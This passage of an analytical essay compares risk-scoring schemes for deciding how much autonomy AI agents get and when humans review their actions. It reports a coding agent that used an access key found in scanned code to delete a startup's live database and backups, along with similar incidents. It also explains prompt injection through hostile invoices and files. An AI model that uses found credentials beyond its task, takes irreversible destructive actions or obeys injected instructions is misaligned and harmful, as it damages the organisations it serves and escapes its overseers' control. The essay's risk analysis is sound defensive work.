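The best defence of score arithmetic is that many risk scales are logarithmic. Suppose each step on both axes multiplies the underlying quantity by the same number *k*. A likelihood of rank *r* is then a constant times *k*^*r*, and a severity of rank *s* is another constant times *k*^*s*. Multiplying the two gives a constant times *k*^(*r* + *s*), so the expected loss depends only on the sum of the ranks.

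The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces an index from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, that adds a frequency rank and a severity rank. The Ministry explains that the sum can be read as the logarithm of the risk. Because each cell covers a range of risks, a cell with a higher sum has a higher typical risk, but some risks in it may be smaller than some in a cell with a lower sum.

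Engineers who study how equipment can fail have a similar option. They traditionally rate each kind of failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, report that the 2018 edition of the international standard for this method includes a version that adds the ratings when the scales are logarithmic. Adding the ratings produces many more ties, because the 1,000 possible combinations give only 28 different sums, compared with 120 different products. As many as 75 combinations can have the same sum. If the scales really are logarithmic, though, combinations with the same sum represent similar risks.

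This defence supports adding ranks rather than multiplying them. If each step is tenfold, a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1 represent ten times as much risk as a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3. Adding the ranks gives 6 and 5, which is the right order, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses it. Unweighted addition also requires steps of the same size for both factors. If a severity step is tenfold and a likelihood step only threefold, each severity step should count about 2.1 times as much as a likelihood step.

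None of the three agent schemes meets these conditions:

- **CBRA** multiplies its ranks, so they would have to be proportional to real quantities. High permissions would need to be exactly three times as dangerous as Low ones, and nothing in the Alliance's descriptions supports that. If its steps were logarithmic instead, the company should add the ranks, and the profiles 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 1 would tie.
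- **ARC** adds its ranks to calculate the average, but the levels of dimensions such as reversibility have no underlying quantity, and the average doesn't affect the tier anyway.
- ***Recursive Governance*** multiplies impact by autonomy. For this to be sound, the worst error of an agent with direct access to a trading system would have to cost only ten times as much as that of an agent that looks up information. Its tool weights roughly double at each step, but it adds the weights themselves, which assumes that one irreversible tool is as risky as ten internal read-only ones. The paper describes the cap of 20 as a choice made for the simulation, which a bank would have to calibrate on its own data.

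The car safety standard ISO 26262 comes closer to justifying the addition of ranks. According to Krisper, its scales for severity, exposure and controllability are all roughly logarithmic, and adding the three ranks reproduces its safety levels. A sum of 6 or less requires no special level, 7 gives level A, and each further point raises the level by one, up to D at 10. But Krisper objects that the ranks are only labels, so changing a scale's spacing would break the correspondence without changing the sums.

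A scheme that fails these conditions might still rank agents well in practice, as Stevens allowed. A test would need to check whether agents with higher scores cause larger losses. The inventory in *Recursive Governance* is simulated and ARC's seven profiles are illustrative, so neither provides such a test.

### Lookup tables

A designer can avoid arithmetic by writing down a tier for every combination of categories, as in the Department of Defense's matrix. Its entries don't follow from adding ranks. If likelihood is ranked from 1 (Improbable) to 5 (Frequent) and severity from 1 (Negligible) to 4 (Catastrophic), a Frequent and Marginal hazard and an Occasional and Catastrophic one both add up to 7, but the first is Serious in the matrix and the second is High, because the matrix gives extra weight to severity.

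Car manufacturers made a similar change to their failure analysis. According to *FMEA RPN calculator*, a page by the maintenance software vendor Sensemore, the industry's newer handbook replaced the product of the three ratings with a table, so that low ratings on the other two can't offset a high severity.

Whoever writes a table must still judge how much one factor should count against another, but does so cell by cell instead of fixing it for every combination at once, as CBRA's formula does. With a table, a reviewer can find the row for an agent with top-level permissions and low ratings elsewhere, see that its tier is "Low" and object. Changing that cell has no effect on the others, whereas changing a weight in *Recursive Governance* could change agents' tiers across the whole inventory. A reviewer can also check that raising a rating never lowers the tier.

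The main limit of lookup tables is their size. A table for CBRA's four factors at three levels needs 81 cells, and one for ARC's twelve dimensions would need over half a million. Even Bara's much smaller delegation table has gaps. A designer could split CBRA into three nine-cell tables, one for autonomy and permissions, one for criticality and impact, and one to combine the two results. That takes 27 judgements instead of 81, but each table discards information. If the first table rates both "high autonomy, low permissions" and "medium autonomy, medium permissions" as Medium, the last table can't distinguish them.

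## Rare catastrophes

A lookup table has one entry for the corner where likelihood is lowest and severity is highest. That entry can't be right for every case, because the lowest likelihood category usually has no lower limit above zero and the highest severity category usually has no upper limit.

### Categories without an end

The drilling matrix that JPT describes gives every loss above $20 million its top severity score. A loss just over $20 million therefore scores the same as one 2,500 times larger, such as the roughly $50 billion that the Macondo blowout cost BP. The US military standard has the same problem, since its Catastrophic category starts at a single death and has no upper limit.

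The lowest band on the likelihood axis has no lower limit. Britain's National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious risks to the country, has five likelihood bands. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the lowest covers everything below 0.2%, so an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance falls in the same band as one with a 1 in a billion chance. The second-lowest band can be very wide too. In the military standard's numerical example, which *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) reproduces, the Remote level runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million.

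### No colour fits the corner cell

In JPT's example, the lowest probability band ends at 1%, so the corner cell covers any chance up to 1% of any loss above $20 million. That cell includes both a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $20 million, which has an expected loss of 2 cents, and a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, which has an expected loss of $500 million.

If the cell is green, the $500 million risk ranks below a 40% chance of losing $5 million, which has an expected loss of $2 million and is presumably red. If the cell is red, the 2-cent risk ranks above a 1% chance of losing $100,000, which has an expected loss of $1,000 and is presumably green. If the cell is yellow, both risks are still misranked, but by one color instead of two.

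Cox's theorem requires this cell to be green, and avoids the difficulty by assuming that severity has an upper limit. In the four-by-four grid, the largest risk in the corner cell then equals the smallest risk in a red cell. The 1993 edition of the military standard sets no such limit, and its matrix, which Krisper reprints, rates an Improbable and Catastrophic hazard Medium, as does the 2012 edition. As with the ounce-sized fuel leak, Medium is the least bad choice for a cell with no upper limit on severity, but it gives an official almost no information about the hazard.

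Some designers add a row for even rarer events. Johnson's *Risk Matrix* reproduces a matrix with a row called Incredible below Improbable. It puts an Improbable catastrophic hazard in class III and an Incredible one in class IV, the lowest. If Incredible meant rarer than 1 in a billion, even a $50 billion loss would have an expected loss of at most $50, so the lowest class could be reasonable. But the assessor would need some reason to believe the hazard is that rare.

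### Whether expected loss is the right measure

Even if the assessor knew the severity and likelihood exactly, one could still object that a small chance of ruin is worse than its expected loss suggests.

Under the simple rule, the earlier $5 check is not worth running, because it prevents only $4 of expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, which makes the value of money logarithmic. On that assumption, an owner with $100 million would pay at most about $4.10 for the check and would also skip it. An owner with $6 million would pay up to $8.60, because the loss would take five sixths of their wealth.

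A firm that takes the action 1,000 times a week for ten years has about a 41% chance of suffering the loss at least once. A large firm can weigh that loss against the reviews it saved, but the loss may put a small firm out of business.

Rare catastrophes deserve extra weight for two further reasons. A permanent mistake removes later options, including the chance to correct it and learn from it. Very small probabilities are also the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Suppose an analysis puts a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the stated one.

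The main argument against giving large accidents extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. For example, $10 million might either remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or prevent two separate deaths that would otherwise certainly happen. The first option saves one life on average and the second saves two. Anyone who picks the first because large accidents are especially terrible accepts one more death on average.

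The extra weight given to severity also needs a limit. Almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so an organisation that weights severity heavily enough will end up forbidding even routine actions such as sending email. Defenders of expected loss reply that the wealth of whoever bears the loss already limits how much extra weight is justified. A government or an insurer that spreads many independent risks can stay close to expected loss, but a small company whose survival depends on one database can't. This reasoning works for financial losses, but how much worse a permanent harm to other people is than its average suggests is a moral question, which can't be answered by choosing a different grid.

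### What clean test runs can show

An assessor's evidence about an AI agent's rare failures is often a record of runs in which nothing went wrong, and such a record can support only limited statistical conclusions.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs would have been more than 95%.

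After 3,000 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That just about reaches the military standard's Remote level, if one run is the unit. Reaching Improbable takes 3 million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one fails.

The bound can be combined with the rule for when a review pays. Testing alone shows that reviews aren't worth their cost only when the bound falls below the break-even failure rate, *c*/(*L* × *d*). The number of clean runs required is therefore 3 × *L* × *d*/*c*. With a $5 review that catches 80% of errors, it grows like this:

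| Loss if wrong | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 320 | 960 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million |
| $50 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 24 billion |

An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would complete the 960 runs in less than a day, the 2.4 million in about 16 months, and the 24 billion in about 13,000 years. Testing can therefore justify removing the human from ordinary actions, but hardly ever from ones that could be catastrophic.

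A record with no disasters puts an upper bound on the risk, but it is also consistent with a risk of zero, so the bound isn't an estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about arguments that physics experiments won't destroy the Earth, and recommends worst-case assumptions when deciding whether a bound is strong enough. An agent with 3,000 clean runs may well have a risk below 1 in a million, but an assessor who enters "Improbable" based on that record is guessing.

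One way to estimate smaller probabilities is to break the failure into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplying the results. If three safeguards each pass 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on each one's failure probability is about 1 in 100, and the product is 1 in a million after only 900 tests. But each safeguard has to be tested in the situation where the others have already failed. If one event can defeat all three, the combined probability is nearer 1 in 100.

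### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. It found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for someone watching the logs to stop it.

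Under a grid that rates tasks, an assessor would have rated the routine task beforehand and probably let the agent work with little supervision. With one that rates permissions, like CBRA, the rating would have depended on whether the assessor knew about the key. Knowing about it would probably have raised the permissions rating from Medium to High.

A grid that rates actions would have done better in theory. Dayos, for example, would surely have put deleting a live database in the tier of actions forbidden to its agent. But a rating doesn't stop an agent that has a working key, so the tier has to match what the agent is technically able to do.

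An assessor using a two-axis matrix could easily have rated both severity and likelihood too low. The military standard's dollar thresholds classify a $500,000 loss as Marginal, even though it could put a young company out of business. The likelihood rating might have assumed that the backups would work. Suppose the assessor put the chance of a wrongful deletion at 1 in 10,000 and the chance that a restore fails at 1 in 100, then multiplied them to get 1 in a million. If the same key opens both the database and the backups, the correct figure is close to 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

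Other cases resemble PocketOS. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), a Russian-language report from July, describes how a Claude model destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and how backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells data security and has an interest in the subject.

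We can't estimate a likelihood from these cases, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. They are better evidence about severity, because they show what an agent with write access to live data can do. An assessor can use that without knowing how often it happens.

### Tiers set by severity alone

The simplest fix is to leave likelihood out. The tier then depends on the worst outcome the agent's permissions allow, so it no longer matters that the lowest likelihood category is open-ended. It also matters less that the highest severity category is open-ended, since a $20 million action and a $50 billion action both go to a person.

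In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. They add that the opacity of current AI models makes such guarantees hard to give. For an agent, the guarantee therefore has to come from outside the model, for instance from running the agent under an account that has no permission to delete anything.

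The drawback is needless review. Suppose an action could lose $5 million, the agent takes it 1,000 times a week, and its true error rate is 1 in 100 million. Reviewing every action at $5 costs $260,000 a year and prevents about $2,080 of expected loss. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the same reviews prevent about $2.1 million. The company can't tell which rate is correct without a huge number of error-free runs, so it spends much of the $260,000 because it doesn't know the error rate.

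Severity alone also does a poor job of distinguishing between general-purpose tools. Any agent that can run arbitrary commands on a live server could wipe it, so every such agent lands in the top tier, including one that only renames variables. The company can avoid this by restricting the agent's permissions. A $2,000 spending cap lowers the worst case as soon as it takes effect, whereas demonstrating a lower error rate takes thousands of runs. An advantage of the approach is that it rewards tighter permissions, the fix that would have helped PocketOS most.

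A veto rule is a milder version in which likelihood still sorts the ordinary cases and only a top severity rating overrides it. The cost of reviews depends on which ratings carry the veto. In ARC all twelve do, and nearly every possible profile ends up High. Even a veto for irreversibility alone would be expensive, because sending an email can't be undone. An agent that sends 2,000 emails a day would need $10,000 worth of reviews a day, mostly of messages that don't matter. Limiting the veto to actions that are both severe and irreversible would exempt most of those emails from review.

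*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests keeping the matrix but adding a "global" category above catastrophic and a priority scale that gives consequence more weight than likelihood. In an agent grid, the new category is useful only if it leads to different treatment from the catastrophic one, such as a second approver or an outright ban.

### The reasonable worst case

The UK register deals with the open-ended top severity category by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which the guide defines as the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that this lets public bodies plan proportionately.

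In 2019, the UK government used two scenarios, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. Pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people, and any other emerging infectious disease would kill 200. According to a speaker in a House of Lords debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2023), Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people by January 2023, about a thousand times the estimate for a disease other than influenza.

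The health department had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, even though its expert committee had cautioned that it could offer no estimate beyond that. With the benefit of hindsight, the Inquiry argues that SARS and the related disease MERS made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It recommends considering several scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies secretariat at the time, told the Inquiry that multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her team had.

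The 2026 register does better on this risk. It rates the impact of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5% to 25% within five years. However, it still has a rule that excludes extremes, and applying that rule still requires a judgement about what counts as extreme.

For agents, that judgement again depends on the unit, because an error with a 1 in 100,000 chance per action will happen about every 20 days if the agent takes 5,000 actions a day. A company that uses reasonable worst cases should therefore apply the test to a year of operation rather than a single action.

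It could also write two scenarios for each type of action, one for the worst error it expects in a year and one for the worst error the permissions allow. This adds little needless restriction, because most actions keep the tier that the first scenario gives them. It does take assessors more time, but an extra half hour for each of 40 types of action adds up to 20 hours, far less than Hammond's team faced. The second scenario for PocketOS would have been "deletes the database and the backups", if someone had looked for stray keys.

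### Bands up to global catastrophe

Wisakanto and colleagues take the opposite approach and extend both scales. Their severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with matching levels for money, jobs and the environment. Likelihood falls in tenfold steps from near certainty to 1 in 100 million. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

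| Chance during the assessment period | 1+ deaths | 700+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This nearly puts an upper limit on the highest band. Deaths among people now alive can't exceed about 8 billion, so the band spans a factor of 16, whereas JPT's has no upper limit. The cell for the rarest global catastrophes covers 5 to 800 expected deaths, so even someone who cares only about expected loss could easily defend a level of 6.

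The likelihood scale has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An assessor who puts a global catastrophe at 1 in a billion must choose between the last two rows, one of which gives a risk level of 6 and the other 0. The published dollar scale values a death at $10 million on most levels, but its fourth level starts at $40 billion, when that rate would give $400 billion. This looks like a mistake, and it would rate a $100 billion loss one level too high.

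The rating of 6 could lead to needless restriction. Hardly anyone can show that a catastrophe is rarer than 1 in a trillion, so any system for which an assessor can describe a plausible path to global catastrophe scores at least 6. The summary reports the highest level across all scenarios, and when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the higher estimate stands. A company that refused to release anything rated 6 might refuse nearly every general-purpose model. Wisakanto and colleagues set no such cut-off and leave the acceptance criteria to the decision-maker.

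They do allow arguments that aren't based on test runs. An assessor may assign a lower likelihood if the system lacks an ability that the path to harm requires. This avoids the 3/*n* limit, but only while the system lacks that ability. At PocketOS, the agent gained the ability when it read a file containing a key.

The likelihoods also refer to a whole system over a period such as one or five years, which suits a decision about whether to release a model. To place a single action in an autonomy tier, a company would have to divide the system's risk among millions of actions, and each share would be far too small to register on the scale.

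## What likelihood means when the hazard is an AI agent

An AI agent's chance of failure is hard to rate, even when failures are common, because it changes with how closely people supervise the agent, who is trying to trick it, which model it runs on and what work it receives. Safety engineers faced part of this problem earlier with ordinary software, and some stopped assigning probabilities to software failures.

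### Rating software by how much it controls

The Department of Defense's military standard also has a table for software that doesn't use probability. The Department explains that finding the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can count how often a type of pump wears out, but software doesn't wear out, and most of it is specific to one application.

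Engineers therefore rate how much control the software has over hardware that could hurt someone. There are five software control categories:

- **1, Autonomous.** The software controls the hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and step in before an accident.
- **2, Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately.
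- **3, Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, and independent backups cover each hazard.
- **4, Influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- **5, No safety impact.** The software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information.

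Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe these categories as degrees of autonomy and call their use a unique feature of the standard. Each combination of category and severity gives an index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
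| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work. At 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. An index of 4 requires only safety tests, and an index of 5 requires no safety work. If a programme skips the work for index 1, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as High. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment for accepting a High risk.

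The Department says this table "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like one. The table uses autonomy as an input and gives the amount of evidence that engineers need. A company could read it in reverse to set an agent's autonomy. If a payment agent's worst error is Critical, having a person complete every payment requires index 3 work, while letting the agent pay with no possibility of intervention requires index 1 work. A company that can't do the index 1 work would have to keep the person.

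Language models fit this scheme badly because an engineer can't predict what a model will do by reading its code. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a presentation from a US Army safety office, concludes that current safety requirements are "likely not adapted" to AI. The office is revising its software control criteria to cover AI, and AI is a listed topic for the next edition of the military standard.

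Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to calculate an accident's probability from the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe the usual practice of setting the software's failure probability to 1, the most pessimistic value. Suppose an agent's mistake can cause a large loss only if a spending limit also fails, and the limit fails once in 1,000 attempts. With the agent's failure probability set to 1, the combined probability is 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood rating depends entirely on the spending limit.

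### Leveson's proposal to rate the controls

Nancy Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that likelihood is the weakest part of the matrix. Engineers usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough, so past failure rates describe different equipment. People also change how they use a system, and she believes systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

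Leveson gives the example of an upgrade to the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of flight information on the displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had duplicates and the software had gone through rigorous development. Leveson objects that duplicates protect against worn-out parts but not against design mistakes, which every copy shares. She adds that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, which rigorous development doesn't correct. This objection about requirements also applies to the Department's software table, though its three most demanding levels do include an analysis of the requirements.

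Leveson's group examined the same helicopter with STPA, a method that starts from the accidents to be prevented and works back to the commands that could cause them. The group found realistic ways that every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable could happen. It also analysed a naval vessel that went into service on the basis of its official assessment. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that Leveson says resembles one of the group's scenarios. The evidence comes from her own projects, and she describes it as anecdotal.

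She proposes two changes to the matrix. One is to rate hazards instead of individual failures. A pilot may cope with losing the altitude reading or the radio, but losing several such systems at once in poor visibility could cause a crash, and a matrix that rates each failure separately misses this. In the PocketOS case, an assessor could have given modest ratings to a misunderstood task, a stray access key and an unreliable backup, but would have found it harder to rate the hazard "the agent deletes the live database" as minor.

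STPA also covers harm from inaction. Mutuel lists four ways a command can be unsafe: someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. An IT agent that leaves a report of a stolen laptop in the queue does harm by failing to act.

Leveson's other change is to estimate likelihood from the strength of the controls. She suggests four steps, from strongest to weakest, which could apply to an agent that might delete a live database as follows:

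| Strength of the control | Example for a database agent |
|---|---|
| 1. The design eliminates the cause | The agent's account can't delete anything, and no other key is within its reach |
| 2. The design makes the cause less common | The company scans its files and removes most stray keys |
| 3. Someone or something detects the problem and limits the harm | Separate backups that staff have tested |
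| 4. Only training and procedures | A written instruction not to delete live data |

IMDA similarly prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may ignore. It describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, with several controls of the strongest kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them. An assessor can check these controls without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. The transfer limit may not stop a wrong payment that falls below it, so that hazard needs its own rating.

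Leveson concedes that four steps may be too few and that the method assumes stronger controls reduce likelihood. The method also gives two agents with the same controls the same rating, even if one errs once in ten actions and the other once in 10,000. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, develops the idea into a replacement for the military matrix.

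### Autonomy as both cause and result

IMDA lists autonomy among the causes of likelihood, because an agent that uses its own judgement is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure. If an organisation then uses the risk rating to choose the agent's autonomy, the reasoning becomes circular:

1. The agent's autonomy affects how likely it is to cause harm.
2. The likelihood and the impact together determine the risk rating.
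3. The rating determines how much autonomy the agent gets.
4. The new level of autonomy changes the likelihood, so the rating is out of date.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer refunds a week and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average cost of $500. A clerk can check a refund for $4 and catches 80% of the errors, so a check pays for itself when the expected loss is above $5. The company rates anything below $5 as low risk and lets the agent handle it alone. It reviews the rating every quarter, using the errors that actually reached customers:

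| Quarter | Who approves refunds | Wrong refunds sent | Expected loss per refund | Rating | Decision for next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clerk | 0.4% | $2 | Low | Remove the clerk |
| 2 | Nobody | 2% | $10 | High | Bring back the clerk |
| 3 | A clerk | 0.4% | $2 | Low | Remove the clerk |

Because the clerk catches errors, the agent looks safe enough to run without one. With a clerk, each refund costs the company $6 in checking and remaining errors. Without one, it costs $10, so removing the clerk costs an extra $52,000 a quarter.

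The rating switches back and forth only when the expected loss without a clerk is between $5 and $25. Below $5, the rating is low with or without a clerk. Above $25, the errors that the clerk misses are enough to keep it high. If the clerk caught 95% of errors, the upper limit would be $100, so a better reviewer makes the problem more common. A company that rates the agent only once, during a supervised trial, would do worse, because it would remove the clerk and never calculate the rating without one.

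Some schemes avoid this circularity. Dayos leaves likelihood out. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises basing autonomy on how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is, neither of which changes when someone removes an approval step.

*Recursive Governance* avoids it too, because its score determines which tests an agent needs, not how much autonomy it gets. Requiring approval for every trade would lower the trade-execution agent's score from 35.2 to 11.2 and move the agent from Tier 1 to Tier 3. If the bank later removed the approvals, the score would return to 35.2 and the agent would need the Tier 1 tests.

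### Rating every agent at the same level of autonomy

An organisation can avoid this circularity by rating every case at one fixed level of autonomy. This is possible because, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers can set autonomy separately from capability. The best level to use is the one at which nobody approves the agent's actions, because the value of a review depends on the errors that would occur without it. At that level, the refund agent's expected loss is $10 every quarter, so the organisation keeps the clerk.

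The assessor should rate the agent without the control that the company is deciding about, but with all its other controls in place. If software limits every refund to $800, the assessor should include that limit in the rating, since the company has no plan to run the agent without it.

A separate rating should then describe the risk with all controls in place. The Department of Defense similarly distinguishes "initial risk", the first assessment of a hazard, which serves as a fixed baseline, from "target risk", the level the manager expects to reach after taking protective measures. IMDA calls the risk that remains after such measures residual risk and asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it.

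For $4, the clerk prevents $8 of the refund agent's $10 in losses per refund. The remaining $2 is the figure to use when deciding whether to run the agent at all. If $2 per refund is too much, the company needs a stronger control or a different way to handle refunds.

The company can estimate the unsupervised error rate while the clerk is still reviewing refunds. If the clerk rejects 16 refunds in 1,000 and catches 80% of errors, the agent made about 20 errors. To measure the catch rate, the company can plant wrong refunds among the real ones and count how many the clerk stops. Without the catch rate, four rejections in 1,000 could mean that the agent is excellent, or that it makes 20 errors and the clerk catches only a fifth of them. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

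The estimate may still be too low for an agent that works in several steps, because a reviewer who stops one error also prevents the errors it would have caused. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads an agent to order far too much or too little.

### Attackers choose when the agent fails

Attackers, unlike fires and floods, adapt to the measures people take against them, as Irwin argues in *Why traditional cyber risk assessment in cybersecurity is broken*. AI agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. An agent that handles ordinary documents almost perfectly may still obey these instructions.

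Liu and colleagues list several recent cases. In March 2025, the security firm Pillar Security disclosed that hidden characters in configuration files could manipulate coding assistants. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80% to 90% of the operation. In that case, the attackers were the agent's users. In December, the researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten AI coding tools. None of these figures is a failure rate, because they don't include the number of attempts.

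A change in the number of attacks can change an agent's risk rating even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent pays invoices and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, losing $200 each time, which is an expected loss of 20 cents per invoice. Someone then writes an invoice that tricks the agent 2% of the time into paying out $50,000. If 1 invoice in 10,000 is of this kind, the expected loss rises to 30 cents. If the method spreads and 1 in 100 is hostile, it rises to $10.20. Attackers can also keep trying, and if each attempt is independent, someone who sends 50 hostile invoices has a 64% chance that at least one works.

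Attackers also go for the largest payments, so severity and likelihood rise together. An assessor who measured both on ordinary invoices would underrate both.

It is easier to establish whether an agent reads material from outsiders, and what it could do if it obeyed them, than to estimate how often attacks will happen. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in IMDA's framework, gives its internal agents access to as much information as possible. For its first public-facing agent, it prepared a special dataset and had employees check outsiders' messages before the agent received them. The company could decide on these measures without estimating the frequency of attacks.

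### Changes to the model or its tools

A measured error rate applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools. According to *Recursive Governance*, the supplier can update the model on its own schedule, so an agent that passed its tests yesterday may be running on a different model today. Staff can also change an agent's instructions without anyone recording this as a change to the model.

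*Recursive Governance* proposes checking the supplier's version automatically and comparing the agent's reasoning with samples from an approved baseline. In a simulation with 17 agents, a common way of setting the alarm threshold for this comparison raised warnings for about 90% of the Tier 1 agents whose behaviour hadn't changed. A threshold matched to the test actually used removed these false alarms and still caught every agent whose behaviour had shifted. Because the agents were simulated, the 90% isn't an estimate of how often real monitoring fails.

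Model updates matter most for high-stakes actions. If an agent needs 16 months of clean runs under the 3/*n* bound before a company can stop reviewing actions that could lose $5 million, it will never get there when the model is updated twice a year and each update restarts the count. A $2,000 payment needs less than a day of runs, so the company can measure the failure rate again after every update.

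Restarting the count from zero after a minor update may be too strict, since most of the agent's behaviour probably stays the same. But the company has to judge how much of the old record still applies. Liu and colleagues advise reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. A company could require approvals again after each change until the agent has passed the same tests again.

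### Tests that differ from real use

An error rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of routine requests wrong and 10% of unusual ones. If 5% of the test requests are unusual, the measured rate is just under 1%. If 30% of real requests are unusual, the true rate is 3.35%, more than three times as high. The company can reduce this problem by recording a separate rate for each kind of request and weighting the rates by how often customers send each kind.

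Weighting doesn't help with cases the tests never included. If a harmful line of reasoning appears once in 1,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that it is missing from the 500 samples that *Recursive Governance* requires for a Tier 1 agent.

An agent's source material can also go out of date. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's policy documents and past answers. During development, the team found that the agent gave wrong answers when it used expired documents. An agent tested on current documents could therefore give more wrong answers as they expire, even if its model stays the same. The team then built a map of the documents, with version and expiry dates, so that the agent uses only current ones.

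Ziosi and colleagues write that the abilities of general-purpose AI depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the other systems that use its output. A test of the model alone leaves most of this out. IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them in use, because nobody can test every outcome beforehand.

### When a rough or measured likelihood is good enough

Defenders of the likelihood axis can reply that a rough estimate is still better than none. The Department of Defense calls it "necessary and appropriate" to use verbal descriptions of probability when there are no data. Even a wide range can be enough to make many decisions. Suppose a review again costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, so it is worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeds $5. An assessor knows only that an agent's error rate is between 0.1% and 2%. If an error costs less than $250, the expected loss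 is below $5 even at the 2% rate, so a review isn't worthwhile. If an error costs more than $5,000, the expected loss is above $5 even at the 0.1% rate, so a review is worthwhile. The twentyfold uncertainty in the error rate matters only when an error costs between $250 and $5,000.

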